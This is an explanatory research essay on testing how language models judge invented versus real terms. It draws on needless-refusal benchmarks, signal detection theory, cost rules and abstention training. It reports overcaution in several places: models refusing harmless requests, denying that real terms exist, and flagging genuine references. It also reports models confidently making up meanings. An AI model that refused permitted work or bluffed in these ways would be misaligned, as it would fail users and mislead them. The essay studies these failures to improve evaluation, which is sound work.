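A fairer test would pair each invented term with a real one that is about equally unfamiliar, and ask the same question about both. One small version, in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), has 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 matched questions about real ones. It also has 20 questions about obscure real facts and 10 about real names that sound invented, such as Vanuatu, to check whether a change to a model makes it refuse too much.

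One of the obscure questions asks for the capital of Nauru, a Pacific island country that has no official capital, although its government sits in the district of Yaren. A model that objected to the question would be right, but a careless judge would record a false alarm, so test authors have to choose their questions carefully.

Countries are also too well documented to stand in for words like "thible". The real terms should come from the three groups that models find hardest, and each group needs its own kind of partner and label.

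| | Where to find real terms | How to make invented partners | What a good model can do without searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rare terms** | Dialect dictionaries and specialist glossaries | Same length, structure and subject, with no match in text collections or searches | Accept more of the real terms than of the invented ones |
| **New terms** | Names and words first recorded after the model's training data ended | Believable names for the next item in the same series | Avoid denying either |
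| **Local terms** | Organisations willing to share their vocabulary | Phrases that staff confirm nobody there uses | Use any context given, or ask, and avoid denying either |

Invented terms have to be checked thoroughly in case they are real but rare. Someone looking for a made-up partner for "thible" might come up with "spurtle", which is a real Scottish word for a porridge stick. Jung and Gonen's search of 3.4 billion documents would be a good start, followed by a live web search and a check of the dictionaries that supplied the real words.

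The people who would use a local term can establish that it is invented, which no search can do. If a surgery's receptionists confirm that they say "the lifeboat" and that nobody there says "the rowing slot", the test has a matched pair of real and invented terms, reliably labelled at least for that surgery. The organisation's terms would have to stay private, which would also keep them out of training data.

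Testers should label each real term with the date of its earliest known use, so that they can compare it with each model's training cutoff, and each invented term with the date somebody last checked that it wasn't in use. They should repeat that check before each round of testing and remove any name that has become real. If the name was already in use when the models answered in earlier rounds, testers should also rescore those results.

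The wording of the questions matters too, because models are more likely to doubt a term when the question suggests it may not exist. Each pair should appear in at least three forms: a direct question about whether the term exists, a question about what it means, and a task that mentions it in passing. People are more likely to meet such words in situations like "My gran's recipe says to stir it with a thible. Can I use a whisk?" than in questions like "Is 'thible' a real word?"

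Graders should first sort the replies without knowing which terms are real. Otherwise, they may read extra doubt into a reply because they know the term is fake. They should separate replies that deny the term exists, those that say the model doesn't recognize it, those that ask the user about it, those that offer a guess labelled as one, and those that simply accept it. After the sorting, the testers should identify which terms are real and count the mistakes.

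A test of rare terms could pair each invented term with a real one and give a point only when the model doubts the invented term and accepts the real one, much as Chen and colleagues score their matched shopping requests in *RPCBench*. A model that doubted everything or accepted everything would then score zero. A model that doubted half of all terms at random would score about 25%, so a useful score has to be well above that. How far above depends on the model's sensitivity, its ability to separate invented terms from real ones.

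The same scoring would be unfair for new terms, because a model without a search tool is mostly lucky when it correctly denies that a term exists, and should earn no credit for it. For new and local terms, testers should publish the share of real terms that the model denies and, separately, the share it says it doesn't recognize. They should also report whether the model gives the right meaning for the terms it accepts, since otherwise it could do well by bluffing.

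The test would need to be fairly large. If a model doubted none of the ten names that sound invented, its true false-alarm rate on such names could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 real terms with no false alarms, and showing this for each of the three groups would take about 300 terms per group.

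## What do benchmarks of needless refusal add?

A model can pass a test made up only of harmful requests, or only of nonsense, by refusing everything. Since 2023 safety researchers have therefore built tests of *needless refusal*, or declining a harmless request because it seems harmful. These tests offer ways to score two opposite mistakes together, and evidence about whether a model can make fewer of one without making more of the other, although nobody designed them to measure doubt about terms.

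### Harmless questions that look harmful

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that share words with dangerous ones, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). It also contains 200 unsafe questions, made by changing the safe ones as little as possible, for example by replacing "a Python process" with "a person". A model therefore can't do well on both sets by refusing everything or by answering everything.

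The models they tested are now outdated, but the pattern is still useful. These figures include partial refusals, such as a reply that objects to "killing time" and then suggests ways to pass the time.

| Model, 2023 | Safe questions refused | Unsafe questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, with Meta's original instructions | 59.6% | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B, without them | 29.6% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, with safety instructions | 18.8% | 96.5% |
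| Mistral 7B, without them | 1.6% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 99.5% |

The safety instructions made Mistral refuse far more unsafe questions, but also more safe ones. In effect, they lowered its *threshold*, the amount of evidence it needed before refusing. GPT-4 did better than the instructed Mistral on both kinds of question, so it must have been better at telling them apart. An instruction to doubt unfamiliar terms could likewise reduce misses without improving a model's ability to recognise invented terms.

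Röttger and colleagues blame most needless refusals on "lexical overfitting", where a model reacts to an alarming word and ignores the rest of the sentence. Similarly, a model that has seen many invented blends like "entermolecule" might doubt any blended word, although real scientific names are often blends. "Endorphin", for example, comes from "endogenous morphine".

### Do the two mistakes trade off?

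Newer models soon answered nearly all of XSTest's safe questions, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of harder ones for *OR-Bench*. A model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests and rewrote each as five harmless requests on a similar subject. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three of the largest or newest models refused. The benchmark also includes 600 toxic prompts to identify models that do well on the harmless ones by accepting everything.

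Cui and colleagues estimate that under 2% of the prompts that passed the vote are harmful. The share could be higher in the hard subset, because models have good reason to refuse a harmful prompt that the vote missed. Anyone who builds a hard test of terms faces the same risk. If testers keep only the "invented" terms that most models accept, they will tend to collect mislabelled real terms.

Across 32 models from 2023 and 2024, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The trade-off also appeared between versions of the same model. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57.4% of the hard harmless prompts in an early release and 12.7% in a later one, but the later release refused only 62% of the toxic prompts.

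Some newer training methods show the same trade-off. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares two of them, R2D and SafeChain, on small reasoning models. R2D made the models refuse many more harmful requests, but often many more harmless ones too. SafeChain reduced needless refusals but gave limited protection against harmful requests.

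But the trade-off isn't universal. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful and harmless instructions for a care robot. The correlation between how often models obeyed harmful instructions and how often they refused harmless ones was -0.099, too close to zero to distinguish from chance. It would have been strongly negative if models had avoided harm by refusing both kinds of instruction.

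These results may differ because the harmless prompts in OR-Bench look much more like harmful ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* supports this explanation. In its tests, almost every model answered almost every harmless biology question, and most of the needless refusals were on questions that bordered on dangerous knowledge.

Jung and Gonen's results for terms follow a similar pattern. Abstention on invented terms was tied much more closely to abstention on rare real terms than to abstention on common ones. A model that rarely doubts common words could therefore still raise many false alarms on rare real words like "thible".

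### Why refusal rates can rank models wrongly

Two benchmarks from 2026 are called *RefusalBench*. For one, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on biology requests in May. They wrote 47 sets of three requests. Within each set the task stays the same, but the protein changes from a harmless human one to one with a higher official risk classification. If a model refuses only one of the three, the task itself can't be the reason.

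The models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of all requests. To see whether they refused the right ones, Weidener and colleagues used a score called Youden's J:

J = share of highest-risk requests refused - share of harmless requests refused

A model scores 1 if it refuses all the highest-risk requests and no harmless ones, and 0 if it refuses both kinds at the same rate, whatever that rate is.

| Model | All requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Highest-risk requests refused | J |
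|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate but hardly distinguished between the two kinds of request. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but first by J. Claude Opus 4.7 made more than twice as many needless refusals as Opus 4.6, with no gain on the highest-risk requests, because Opus 4.6 already refused all of them. Weidener and colleagues suspect that filters around Anthropic's models caused some of the models' refusals, so the figures apply to the products people use and not necessarily to the models alone.

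J also depends on which requests count as harmful. Even the highest-risk requests in the main test had a legitimate research purpose, so refusing them wasn't clearly right. When Weidener and colleagues replaced them with 15 plainly harmful requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's J rose from 0.13 to 0.92 and GPT-5.4 Mini's fell from 0.38 to 0.06. In a test of terms, J would similarly depend on which invented terms were used. A model might easily reject "Silver Pine" as the name of a bacterium but accept "Luminaricella splendens".

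Youden's J can be calculated for any test that reports both misses and false alarms. In Kim and colleagues' test of reference checking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both caught about 91% of faulty references. Subtracting the share of real references each model wrongly flagged gives a J of 0.76 for Claude but only 0.21 for DeepSeek.

However, J gives the two mistakes equal weight. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 both score 0.43 on the same test, although Gemini flagged 5.0% of real references and GPT-5.1 flagged 41.1%. A researcher with a long, mostly genuine reference list would probably prefer Gemini, even though it caught far fewer of the faulty ones.

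### The other RefusalBench

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) study abstention, which they call refusal, in a separate benchmark also named *RefusalBench*. They start with a question that a model can answer from a passage, then change the question or the passage. In one example, the passage says that the East India Company gained a foothold in India in 1611. They shorten the company's name in the question to "the company" and add the Dutch East India Company to the passage, so the question no longer has a single answer.

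Questions with alterations slight enough that a competent model should still answer serve as controls. Models that abstained less often on unanswerable questions also tended to abstain less often on answerable ones. In the single-passage version, the correlation between needless abstentions and failures to abstain was -0.78. GPT-4o failed to abstain on only 4.3% of unanswerable questions, but it declined to answer more than 60% of answerable ones.

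A model that abstained also had to choose a reason from a list that included "false premise". On average, models wrongly gave that reason for 8.8% of answerable questions with a single passage and 12.4% of those with several passages. This is fairly close to a false alarm, because the model objects to a true premise. In *RPCBench*, the test of shopping requests, models wrongly criticised only 0.55% of sound requests.

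The higher rates may come partly from the design, since Muhamed and colleagues deliberately made the answerable questions slightly confusing and offered "false premise" as a reply. The mix of questions may also explain why the rate was higher with several passages, since about 39% of the answerable questions in that version came from alterations meant to suggest a false premise, compared with about 18% in the single-passage version.

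Models more often gave the milder reason that information was missing. They gave it for about a fifth of answerable questions and, in the single-passage version, for 40% of questions with a false premise. The scoring counts it as the wrong reason for a false premise. But it would often be the better reply to a question about an unfamiliar term, because it can be true even when the term is real.

### Judging a request harmful and judging a term unreal

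When a model refuses a request on safety grounds, it has judged the request harmful, which is different from doubting that a term is real. A request often contains enough information to show that it is harmless. Anyone who knows what a Python process is, for example, can see that killing one hurts nobody. Models could therefore improve on XSTest by reading whole sentences better, but even careful reading cannot show whether "thible" is a word. Progress on needless refusal is thus weak evidence that false alarms on rare terms have become less common.

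Röttger and colleagues argue that developers can reasonably tolerate some needless refusals if this makes a model much safer, because a needless refusal is unhelpful but doesn't obviously cause harm itself. The same argument works when a model says it doesn't recognize a real term, but it is weaker when the model denies that the term exists, because the denial misleads the user.

In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined whether three open models with 8 billion to 12 billion parameters handle abstention and safety refusal separately. For each model, they averaged the internal numbers over answerable questions and over unanswerable ones, and used the difference as a direction for abstention. They combined the directions from questions with missing evidence, questions with false premises and unsolvable maths problems.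 They derived a direction for safety refusal by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones.

The two directions partly overlapped, with a similarity between 0.25 and 0.68 depending on the model, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Lim and colleagues then shifted the models' internal numbers along each direction and asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. The answer is Cleopatra. Llama 3.1 8B replied that there was no record of such a person when it was shifted towards abstention, but when it was shifted towards safety refusal, it replied that it couldn't provide information on that.

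The two behaviours are distinct, but changing one can change the other. When the researchers shifted the models away from abstention, the models answered 72% to 100% of harmful requests, almost all of which they had previously refused. A developer who reduced false alarms this way might also remove much of a model's protection against misuse.

Strengthening abstention also made the models abstain more often when they had no reason to. On 50 conversational openers, the abstention rate rose from 8–14% to 64–90%. Llama had answered "Hey man, what's up?" normally, but after the shift it replied that there was no earlier conversation or context. The direction may therefore capture a general tendency to withhold an answer, not only a response to missing knowledge.

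One reply shows how this kind of change can create a false alarm. The researchers gave Llama a passage about the vBNS, a real computer network, and asked what the network installed in 1999. They shifted the model along the direction they had taken from false-premise questions alone. Llama replied that the vBNS was "not a known entity" and that the question seemed to concern a network that didn't exist, even though the passage described it. This is one reply from a small model under a strong artificial shift, and training a model to abstain might not have the same effect.

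### False alarms that the scoring can hide

None of these benchmarks measures how often models deny that real terms exist, and some of their scoring rules would hide such denials. For XSTest's questions about nonsensical discrimination or fictional people's private details, a reply that rejects the question as senseless counts as full compliance. That rule makes sense for a request for James Bond's social security number, but if testers applied it to rare terms, a false denial would count as a good answer.

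Röttger and colleagues noticed something close to a false alarm. Llama 2 called ordinary questions, such as how to blow up a balloon, "not meaningful" when it was given Meta's original instructions, but answered them when those instructions were removed. The instructions emphasised safety and also told the model to explain when a question made no sense, so either part could have caused the replies. The example is old and anecdotal, but it suggests that a model can express a safety refusal as doubt about meaning.

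Needless refusal could affect people whose professional vocabulary sounds dangerous. *Defensive Refusal Bias* draws on 2,390 examples from a college competition in defending computer networks. Models refused legitimate requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as requests with the same meaning in neutral words. Telling the model that the user had permission made refusals more common. Nobody seems to have tested whether vouching for a term ("this is what our team calls it") can backfire in the same way.

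If a security team's nickname for a tool is unfamiliar and alarming, a model might decline to answer because it doesn't recognise the name or because the name sounds like an attack. A test that records only whether the model answered can't separate these causes. Weidener and colleagues label each reply with one of 16 reasons, including safety policy, lack of information and outdated knowledge, but they have no label for a claim that something doesn't exist. Adding one would let researchers look for such claims in replies they have already collected.

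## How much doubt is worth its cost?

Youden's J treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad, and it doesn't account for how often people ask about invented terms. The relative harm of the two errors and the frequency of invented terms both matter when a developer decides how readily a model should doubt. Users may almost never ask a hospital's in-house chatbot about an invented term, while a tool that checks reference lists regularly processes citations to invented papers.

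Psychologists study decisions like this with signal detection theory. As *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes it, someone judging whether a faint stimulus appeared gets evidence that varies from one occasion to the next. They answer "yes" when the evidence passes a certain level, which they can move to suit the rewards and penalties. For an unfamiliar term, the evidence is whatever inside the model suggests the term is invented, such as how weakly the model recognises it. Invented terms produce more of this evidence on average, but some real words, like "thible", produce more than some invented ones.

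### Separating sensitivity from threshold

Let H be the share of invented terms that a model doubts, and F the share of real terms that it doubts. If the evidence for each group follows a bell curve with the same spread, two formulas separate the model's ability from its readiness to doubt:

d' = z(H) - z(F)

c = -(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 1.28 and 10% becomes about -1.28. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. It is 0 for a model that can't separate the groups. The threshold, c, is positive for a model that is slow to doubt and negative for one that is quick to doubt.

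*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses these formulas to study how language models decide whether to act. On one test of when to call a software tool, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini scored almost the same, 65% and 64%, but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it most of the time. A developer who saw only the scores wouldn't know which model needed to call the tool more often.

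Applied to Kim and colleagues' results for checking references, the formulas give the following values.

| Model | Faulty references caught (H) | Real references flagged (F) | Sensitivity (d') | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 2.4 | -0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 1.2 | -0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 0.8 | -0.9 |

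Gemini and GPT-5.1 tie on J, but Gemini has the higher sensitivity. If Gemini flagged real references only as often as GPT-5.1 does, it would probably catch about 91% of the faulty ones, assuming the bell curves are a fair description.

Ranking models by accuracy can put them in the wrong order. In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked five models whether a photograph was taken within 150 metres of a claimed place. Ranking the models by accuracy reversed their order, because some were much more willing than others to say yes.

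These numbers still depend on the test. Dong and colleagues warn that a threshold measured on an ordinary benchmark reflects that benchmark's mix of examples, so it can't be compared with a threshold from another benchmark. Sensitivity and J also depend on the examples.

### Testing people with things that don't exist

Psychologists and market researchers faced the same measurement problem with people. In 1972 a consumer survey asked respondents how familiar they were with items that did not exist. As with BullshitBench, anyone who rejected everything got the best result.

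*The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) describes a questionnaire that avoids this. It lists 150 names and terms in ten categories, and three of the 15 in each category are made-up items called *foils*. People rate their familiarity with each item from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). *Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique* (Paulhus and Harms, 2004) reprints the physical sciences page, where "cholarine", "ultralipid" and "plates of parallax" appear among real items such as "hydroponics".

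The psychologists' labels are reversed because their "yes" answer means recognizing a term. They call claiming to know cholarine a "false alarm", which corresponds to a model's miss.

In a first trial with 44 students, the ability to tell real items from invented ones correlated at 0.48 with scores on an IQ test. The general readiness to claim knowledge correlated at 0.40 with how knowledgeable the students thought they were. Accuracy was only weakly related to self-rated knowledge, and readiness to claim knowledge was only weakly related to IQ, so knowing more and claiming more seem to be separate traits. Accuracy was still linked to ability when people were warned about the invented items.

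The rating scale also let Paulhus and Harms count a person as claiming an item at a rating of 1 or above, 2 or above, and so on, which gave six pairs of rates for each person. Ratings from a model could likewise show how its mistakes would change at several thresholds, while yes-or-no answers show its mistakes at only one.

In June 2023 Ann Speed, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, gave the questionnaire to GPT-3.5. The model got a perfect score twice, and Speed dropped the questionnaire because it evidently wouldn't detect made-up answers (Speed 2023, *Assessing the nature of large language models*). Yet GPT-3.5 passed fewer than 6% of the mixed questions in HypoTermQA.

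The difference probably arises because the questionnaire tests familiarity directly, while HypoTermQA's questions presuppose that their terms are real. The questionnaire's real items also come largely from a list of things that an educated American should know, and a model can tell those from foils without being able to tell a rare word like "thible" from an invented one.

### The cost rule

Suppose the probability that a particular term is invented is p. Let C_M be the cost of a miss and C_F the cost of a false alarm. Going along with the term has an expected cost of p × C_M, and doubting it has an expected cost of (1 - p) × C_F. Doubt is therefore the cheaper choice when:

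p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If doubting a real term and accepting an invented one are equally harmful, the model should doubt a term only when it is more likely invented than real. If accepting an invented term is nine times as harmful, the model should doubt any term with more than a 10% chance of being invented.

Each cost is a difference between two outcomes. C_F is how much worse off the user is after a false alarm than after a correct acceptance. If the model would have explained the real term wrongly, doubting it does the user little harm and may help.

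The probability p depends on the base rate as well as the evidence. Take the earlier example of a model that fails to recognise 10% of older real medicines and 95% of invented ones. If 5% of the names people ask about are invented, the odds of invention start at 1 to 19. Failing to recognise a name multiplies those odds by 9.5, which gives odds of 1 to 2, or a probability of one in three. If doubting a real medicine is as bad as accepting an invented one, the model should still treat the medicine as real, although it shouldn't make up a dose for it.

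The rule also requires a credible estimate of p, and a model's stated confidence may not be one. When models in *GeoContext* wrongly accepted a location, they reported at least 80% confidence in 83.8% of cases.

### A thousand unfamiliar terms

In a hypothetical case, people ask a model about 1,000 unfamiliar terms, of which 50 are invented. The model doubts 90% of the invented terms and 10% of the real ones, so d' is about 2.56 and c is 0.

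The model catches 45 of the inventions and misses five. It also doubts 95 of the 950 real terms, so only 45 of its 140 doubts, or 32%, are right. The same model would look much better on a balanced test. If 500 of the 1,000 terms were invented, it would catch 450 and raise 50 false alarms, so 90% of its doubts would be right.

A model that never doubted anything would make 50 mistakes on the original thousand, half as many as this one. To find the best threshold, let r be the base rate. The theory gives:

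β = ((1 - r) / r) × (C_F / C_M)

best c = ln(β) / d'

*Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias* uses this formula to work out how cautious monkeys should be in a detection task, given how often targets appear and what each outcome is worth. For the thousand terms, if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, β is 19 and the best c is about 1.15. The model then doubts about 55% of the invented terms and 0.8% of the real ones. That leaves about 22 misses and seven false alarms, or about 30 mistakes in total, down from 100.

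The original threshold is the best one only if a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm. The next table shows how the best threshold changes with that ratio, for the same model and the same thousand terms.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Invented terms doubted | Real terms doubted | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.8% | 22 | 7 |
| 5 | 78% | 3.6% | 11 | 34 |
| 19 | 90% | 10% | 5 | 95 |
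| 100 | 97% | 26% | 1 | 250 |

A developer who tuned this model on a balanced test, counting misses and false alarms equally, would choose the threshold in the third row. But with that threshold the model would doubt far too often on the thousand terms, unless misses were harmful enough to justify the extra false alarms.

Better sensitivity helps however false alarms are weighted against misses. If the two are weighted equally, raising d' from 2.56 to 3.5 would cut the total from about 30 mistakes to about 14.

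The 0.8% is the least reliable figure in the example, because it comes from the far end of a bell curve. Real terms may include a small group, such as local terms, that the model rates as very likely invented. In that case, a stricter threshold would remove fewer false alarms than the formula predicts. Testers would have to measure the model's false alarms at the stricter threshold to find out.

### Paying to find out

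A model can often search the web or ask the user instead of choosing between doubt and acceptance. Doing so has its own cost, C_A, in time, money or patience. If it settles the matter, it is the best choice when C_A is smaller than both p × C_M and (1 - p) × C_F, which means that p lies between C_A / C_M and 1 - C_A / C_F.

Suppose a miss wastes 20 minutes, a false alarm wastes five, and a search takes one. If the model can't search, it should doubt any term with more than a 20% chance of being invented. If it can search, it should accept terms below 5%, search for those between 5% and 80%, and doubt those above 80%. If a search takes more than four minutes, it isn't worthwhile for any term.

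Many searches are inconclusive. If half of them leave the probability unchanged, the average time spent per conclusive search doubles to two minutes, and searching is worthwhile only when the probability is between 10% and 60%. A web search for a local term will usually find nothing useful. Asking the user is more promising if they know where the term came from.

### Why models guess

In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked for context. PGGB is a real program for comparing genomes, so a chatbot that called the term invented would also have been wrong.

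Kalai and colleagues explain such guesses through scoring. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know", and takes away L points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability q of being right can expect q - (1 - q) × L points from answering. That is more than zero only when:

q > L / (1 + L)

If a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, a one-point penalty for wrong answers makes answering worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% confident. This threshold rises to 75% with a three-point penalty and 90% with a nine-point penalty. Most popular tests have no penalty, so the threshold is zero.

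This is the cost rule in another form. The point that a model gives up by staying silent corresponds to C_F, and the penalty for a wrong answer corresponds to C_M. If there is no penalty, C_M is zero and doubt is never worth expressing. The rules differ in that q is the chance that the answer is right, not the chance that the term is real. This matters for rare terms, because a model could have good evidence that "thible" is a word and still be unlikely to explain it correctly.

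To show how scoring affects developers' choices, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each factual question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. This check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's share of right answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With one point off for each wrong answer, the check raised the model's average score from 0.43 to 0.52.

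The researchers also told the models how each question would be scored. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points, so they would have done better to abstain every time.

Kalai and colleagues want tests to print the penalty next to the question. This indicates how cautious a model should be in that test, but not how cautious it should be at work, where people rarely state a penalty. OpenAI's 2025 paper on the same subject says that an ideal penalty might reflect real harm, but calls this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the product and the users. In the later paper's example, making up a meaning for an acronym does less harm than making up a capacity limit for an elevator. Most failures to spot an invented term are probably closer in harm to the acronym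 error, though missing an invented drug could be closer to the elevator error.

### How often are unfamiliar terms invented?

Ordinary people's questions offer a partial guide to the base rate. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) examined about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Using the most popular reply to each question to identify mistaken premises, it found them in about 25% of the questions.

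Very few of those premises concerned things that don't exist. Yu and colleagues sorted 50 of the faulty questions by type, and three of them (6%) assumed the existence of something that wasn't there. That suggests a rate of about 1.5% across all the questions, though with such a small sample the true figure could be from about 0.3% to 4%. In their printed example, which doesn't involve an invented term either, the user asks what happens to the 70 gigabytes that seem to be missing from a one-terabyte hard disk, when no space is missing.

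Invented terms were therefore probably rare on that forum. But most of its questions use everyday words, and the relevant base rate is the share of *unfamiliar* terms that are invented, which could be much higher. The questions also date from before 2020, when chatbots were not yet giving people fabricated references.

That has changed, at least for librarians. Roth (2026) quotes one, Marcyk, who could once be "relatively certain" that any citation a person sent her existed somewhere. Gizmodo's *Librarians Aren’t Hiding Secret Books From You That Only AI Knows About* reports that Sarah Falls, head of researcher engagement at the Library of Virginia, estimates that chatbots write about 15% of the reference questions emailed to the library. Only some of those contain fake citations, so the share of questions with an invented source is probably well below 15%.

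If 15% of the terms it checked were invented, the model in the worked example would be right in 61% of its doubts. If only 1% were invented, it would be right in 8%. The same model could therefore be useful at a library's reference desk where invented terms are common, but a nuisance on a forum where they are rare.

The base rate can also change faster than developers retrain models. When the badger saying spread online in 2025, many people must have typed invented idioms into Google to see what would happen. A threshold that was right the week before would have been too lenient that week and perhaps too strict a few months later.

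### What do the mistakes cost?

The best-known legal case involved a $5,000 fine. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, recount that lawyers submitted research containing court cases that they believed were real but a model had invented. The model's original error was to fabricate the cases, not to accept somebody else's term. But a second model that summarised one of those cases instead of doubting it would have helped spread the fabrication.

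The same paper says that made-up medical answers could be life-threatening and that doctors worry about malpractice claims. These are reasons to expect a high C_M, but they don't measure it. Bixonimania got as far as a peer-reviewed paper, which shows that a miss can spread, but not that it harmed a patient.

Lost time is easier to measure. The Library of Virginia describes its staff's searches for non-existent documents as time-consuming and fruitless. Falls points out that a unique record is especially hard to rule out because a librarian can't check it against other copies. These searches begin when a chatbot gives somebody a false reference, so the mistake may waste the time of a librarian who never used the model.

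False alarms also waste time, as they did for the programmer whose assistant kept replacing a correct model name. They can make people's beliefs less accurate too, as when ChatGPT's denial of Machado's prize led Earp to doubt his memory of the news. Neither case shows how often such harm occurs or how it compares with the harm from misses, so neither is a basis for setting a ratio of 5, 19 or 100.

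The cost rule considers one term at a time, so it leaves out the effect of false alarms on trust. Falls suggests that people often don't believe librarians who correctly tell them that a record doesn't exist. If people resist a correct denial from an expert, they may also resist one from a chatbot, particularly one that is often wrong. In the worked example, two out of three doubts are mistaken. Someone who noticed this would have good reason to ignore all of them, including the 45 that were right, so each false alarm would make later correct doubts less useful.

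### Who gets the false alarms?

An overall false-alarm rate can hide large differences between users. Suppose 100 of the 950 real terms in the worked example come from people who use rare or local vocabulary, and the model doubts 60 of them. The other 850 real terms account for the remaining 35 of the 95 false alarms. The overall rate is still 10%, but the model doubts 60% of the first group's terms and about 4% of everyone else's.

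Specialists are likely to be in the first group, because many of their terms rarely appear in training text. An experienced specialist can usually dismiss a mistaken doubt in seconds, but a student who has just first heard the term in a lecture can't.

False alarms are harder to correct for people who speak a language or dialect with little written text, because a model's training text contains few of their words and a web search may not find them either. If a chatbot tells a child that her grandmother's word for something isn't a real word, the grandmother may be the only evidence that the chatbot is wrong. A false alarm like this does more harm than wasting the minute it takes to ask again.

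Staff who use in-house terms can also expect many false alarms, and they probably gain little when the model's doubt is correct. Hardly anyone at a doctors' surgery has a reason to ask about an invented kind of appointment. People who test a chatbot with made-up idioms benefit more from its doubt and seldom use terms that it wrongly rejects. With a single threshold for both groups, the surgery's staff get false alarms from a check that mostly helps other people.

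Developers can reduce this unfairness when they know the setting. In a workplace assistant, the base rate of invented terms is probably very low, and d' for local terms is close to zero because the model recognises almost none of them. Since so few terms are invented, the assistant should treat an unfamiliar term as real and, if it needs the meaning, ask the user, since a receptionist can explain "the lifeboat" in one sentence.

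## Can a model be made to doubt more accurately, and not just more often?

A developer can easily make a model doubt more terms. It is harder to tell whether the extra doubts are accurate, because many studies emphasise one figure, such as the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines. Readers also need the share of answerable questions it declines to tell whether the model has become better at distinguishing the two kinds or just declines more readily.

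Very little of this research tests unfamiliar terms. Most of it concerns general questions, puzzles or decisions about using tools, so applying its findings to words like "thible" is partly inference.

### Training a model to admit ignorance

R-Tuning, a method that Zhang, Diao and colleagues published in 2024, first tests a model on questions with known answers. It then trains the model to add "I am sure" to the answers it got right and "I am unsure" to those it got wrong. Applied to terms, this would teach a model to admit that it can't define a word. But the model would give the same reply to "thible" as to an invented word, because it can define neither.

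*Alignment for Honesty*, a paper from 2023, also measured the side effects of such training. Its score for excess caution, over-conservativeness, is the share of questions a model declines after the training, out of those it answered correctly before. Its prudence score is the share the model declines out of those it couldn't answer. The overall honesty score rewards prudence and penalises excess caution equally, so a model that declines everything scores no better than one that declines nothing.

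This works well for general knowledge but less well for rare terms, because the standard for judging doubt is what the model could do before. If it couldn't define "thible" then, doubting the word later would count as prudence, even though the word is real.

A newer approach changes the rewards used in training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) presents a version called Reinforced Hesitation, which turns the penalty scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests into a training reward. The model loses points for a wrong answer but not for saying "I don't know."

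To test whether instructions alone would work, Mohamadi and colleagues first told 11 leading models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer and allowed them to abstain. The models typically declined fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, even when the penalty was 100 points. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded to a stated penalty, but too weakly.

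Training had a much larger effect. On logic puzzles, a small model trained with a one-point penalty declined about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, and its errors fell from about 15% to under 2%. On difficult maths problems, a larger model gave these results:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
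| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the model gave about one fewer right answer and about five fewer wrong ones per hundred problems than it did with no penalty. Raising the penalty from one point to ten lost about 25 more right answers and avoided only three or four more wrong ones. On the logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 led the model to decline every puzzle.

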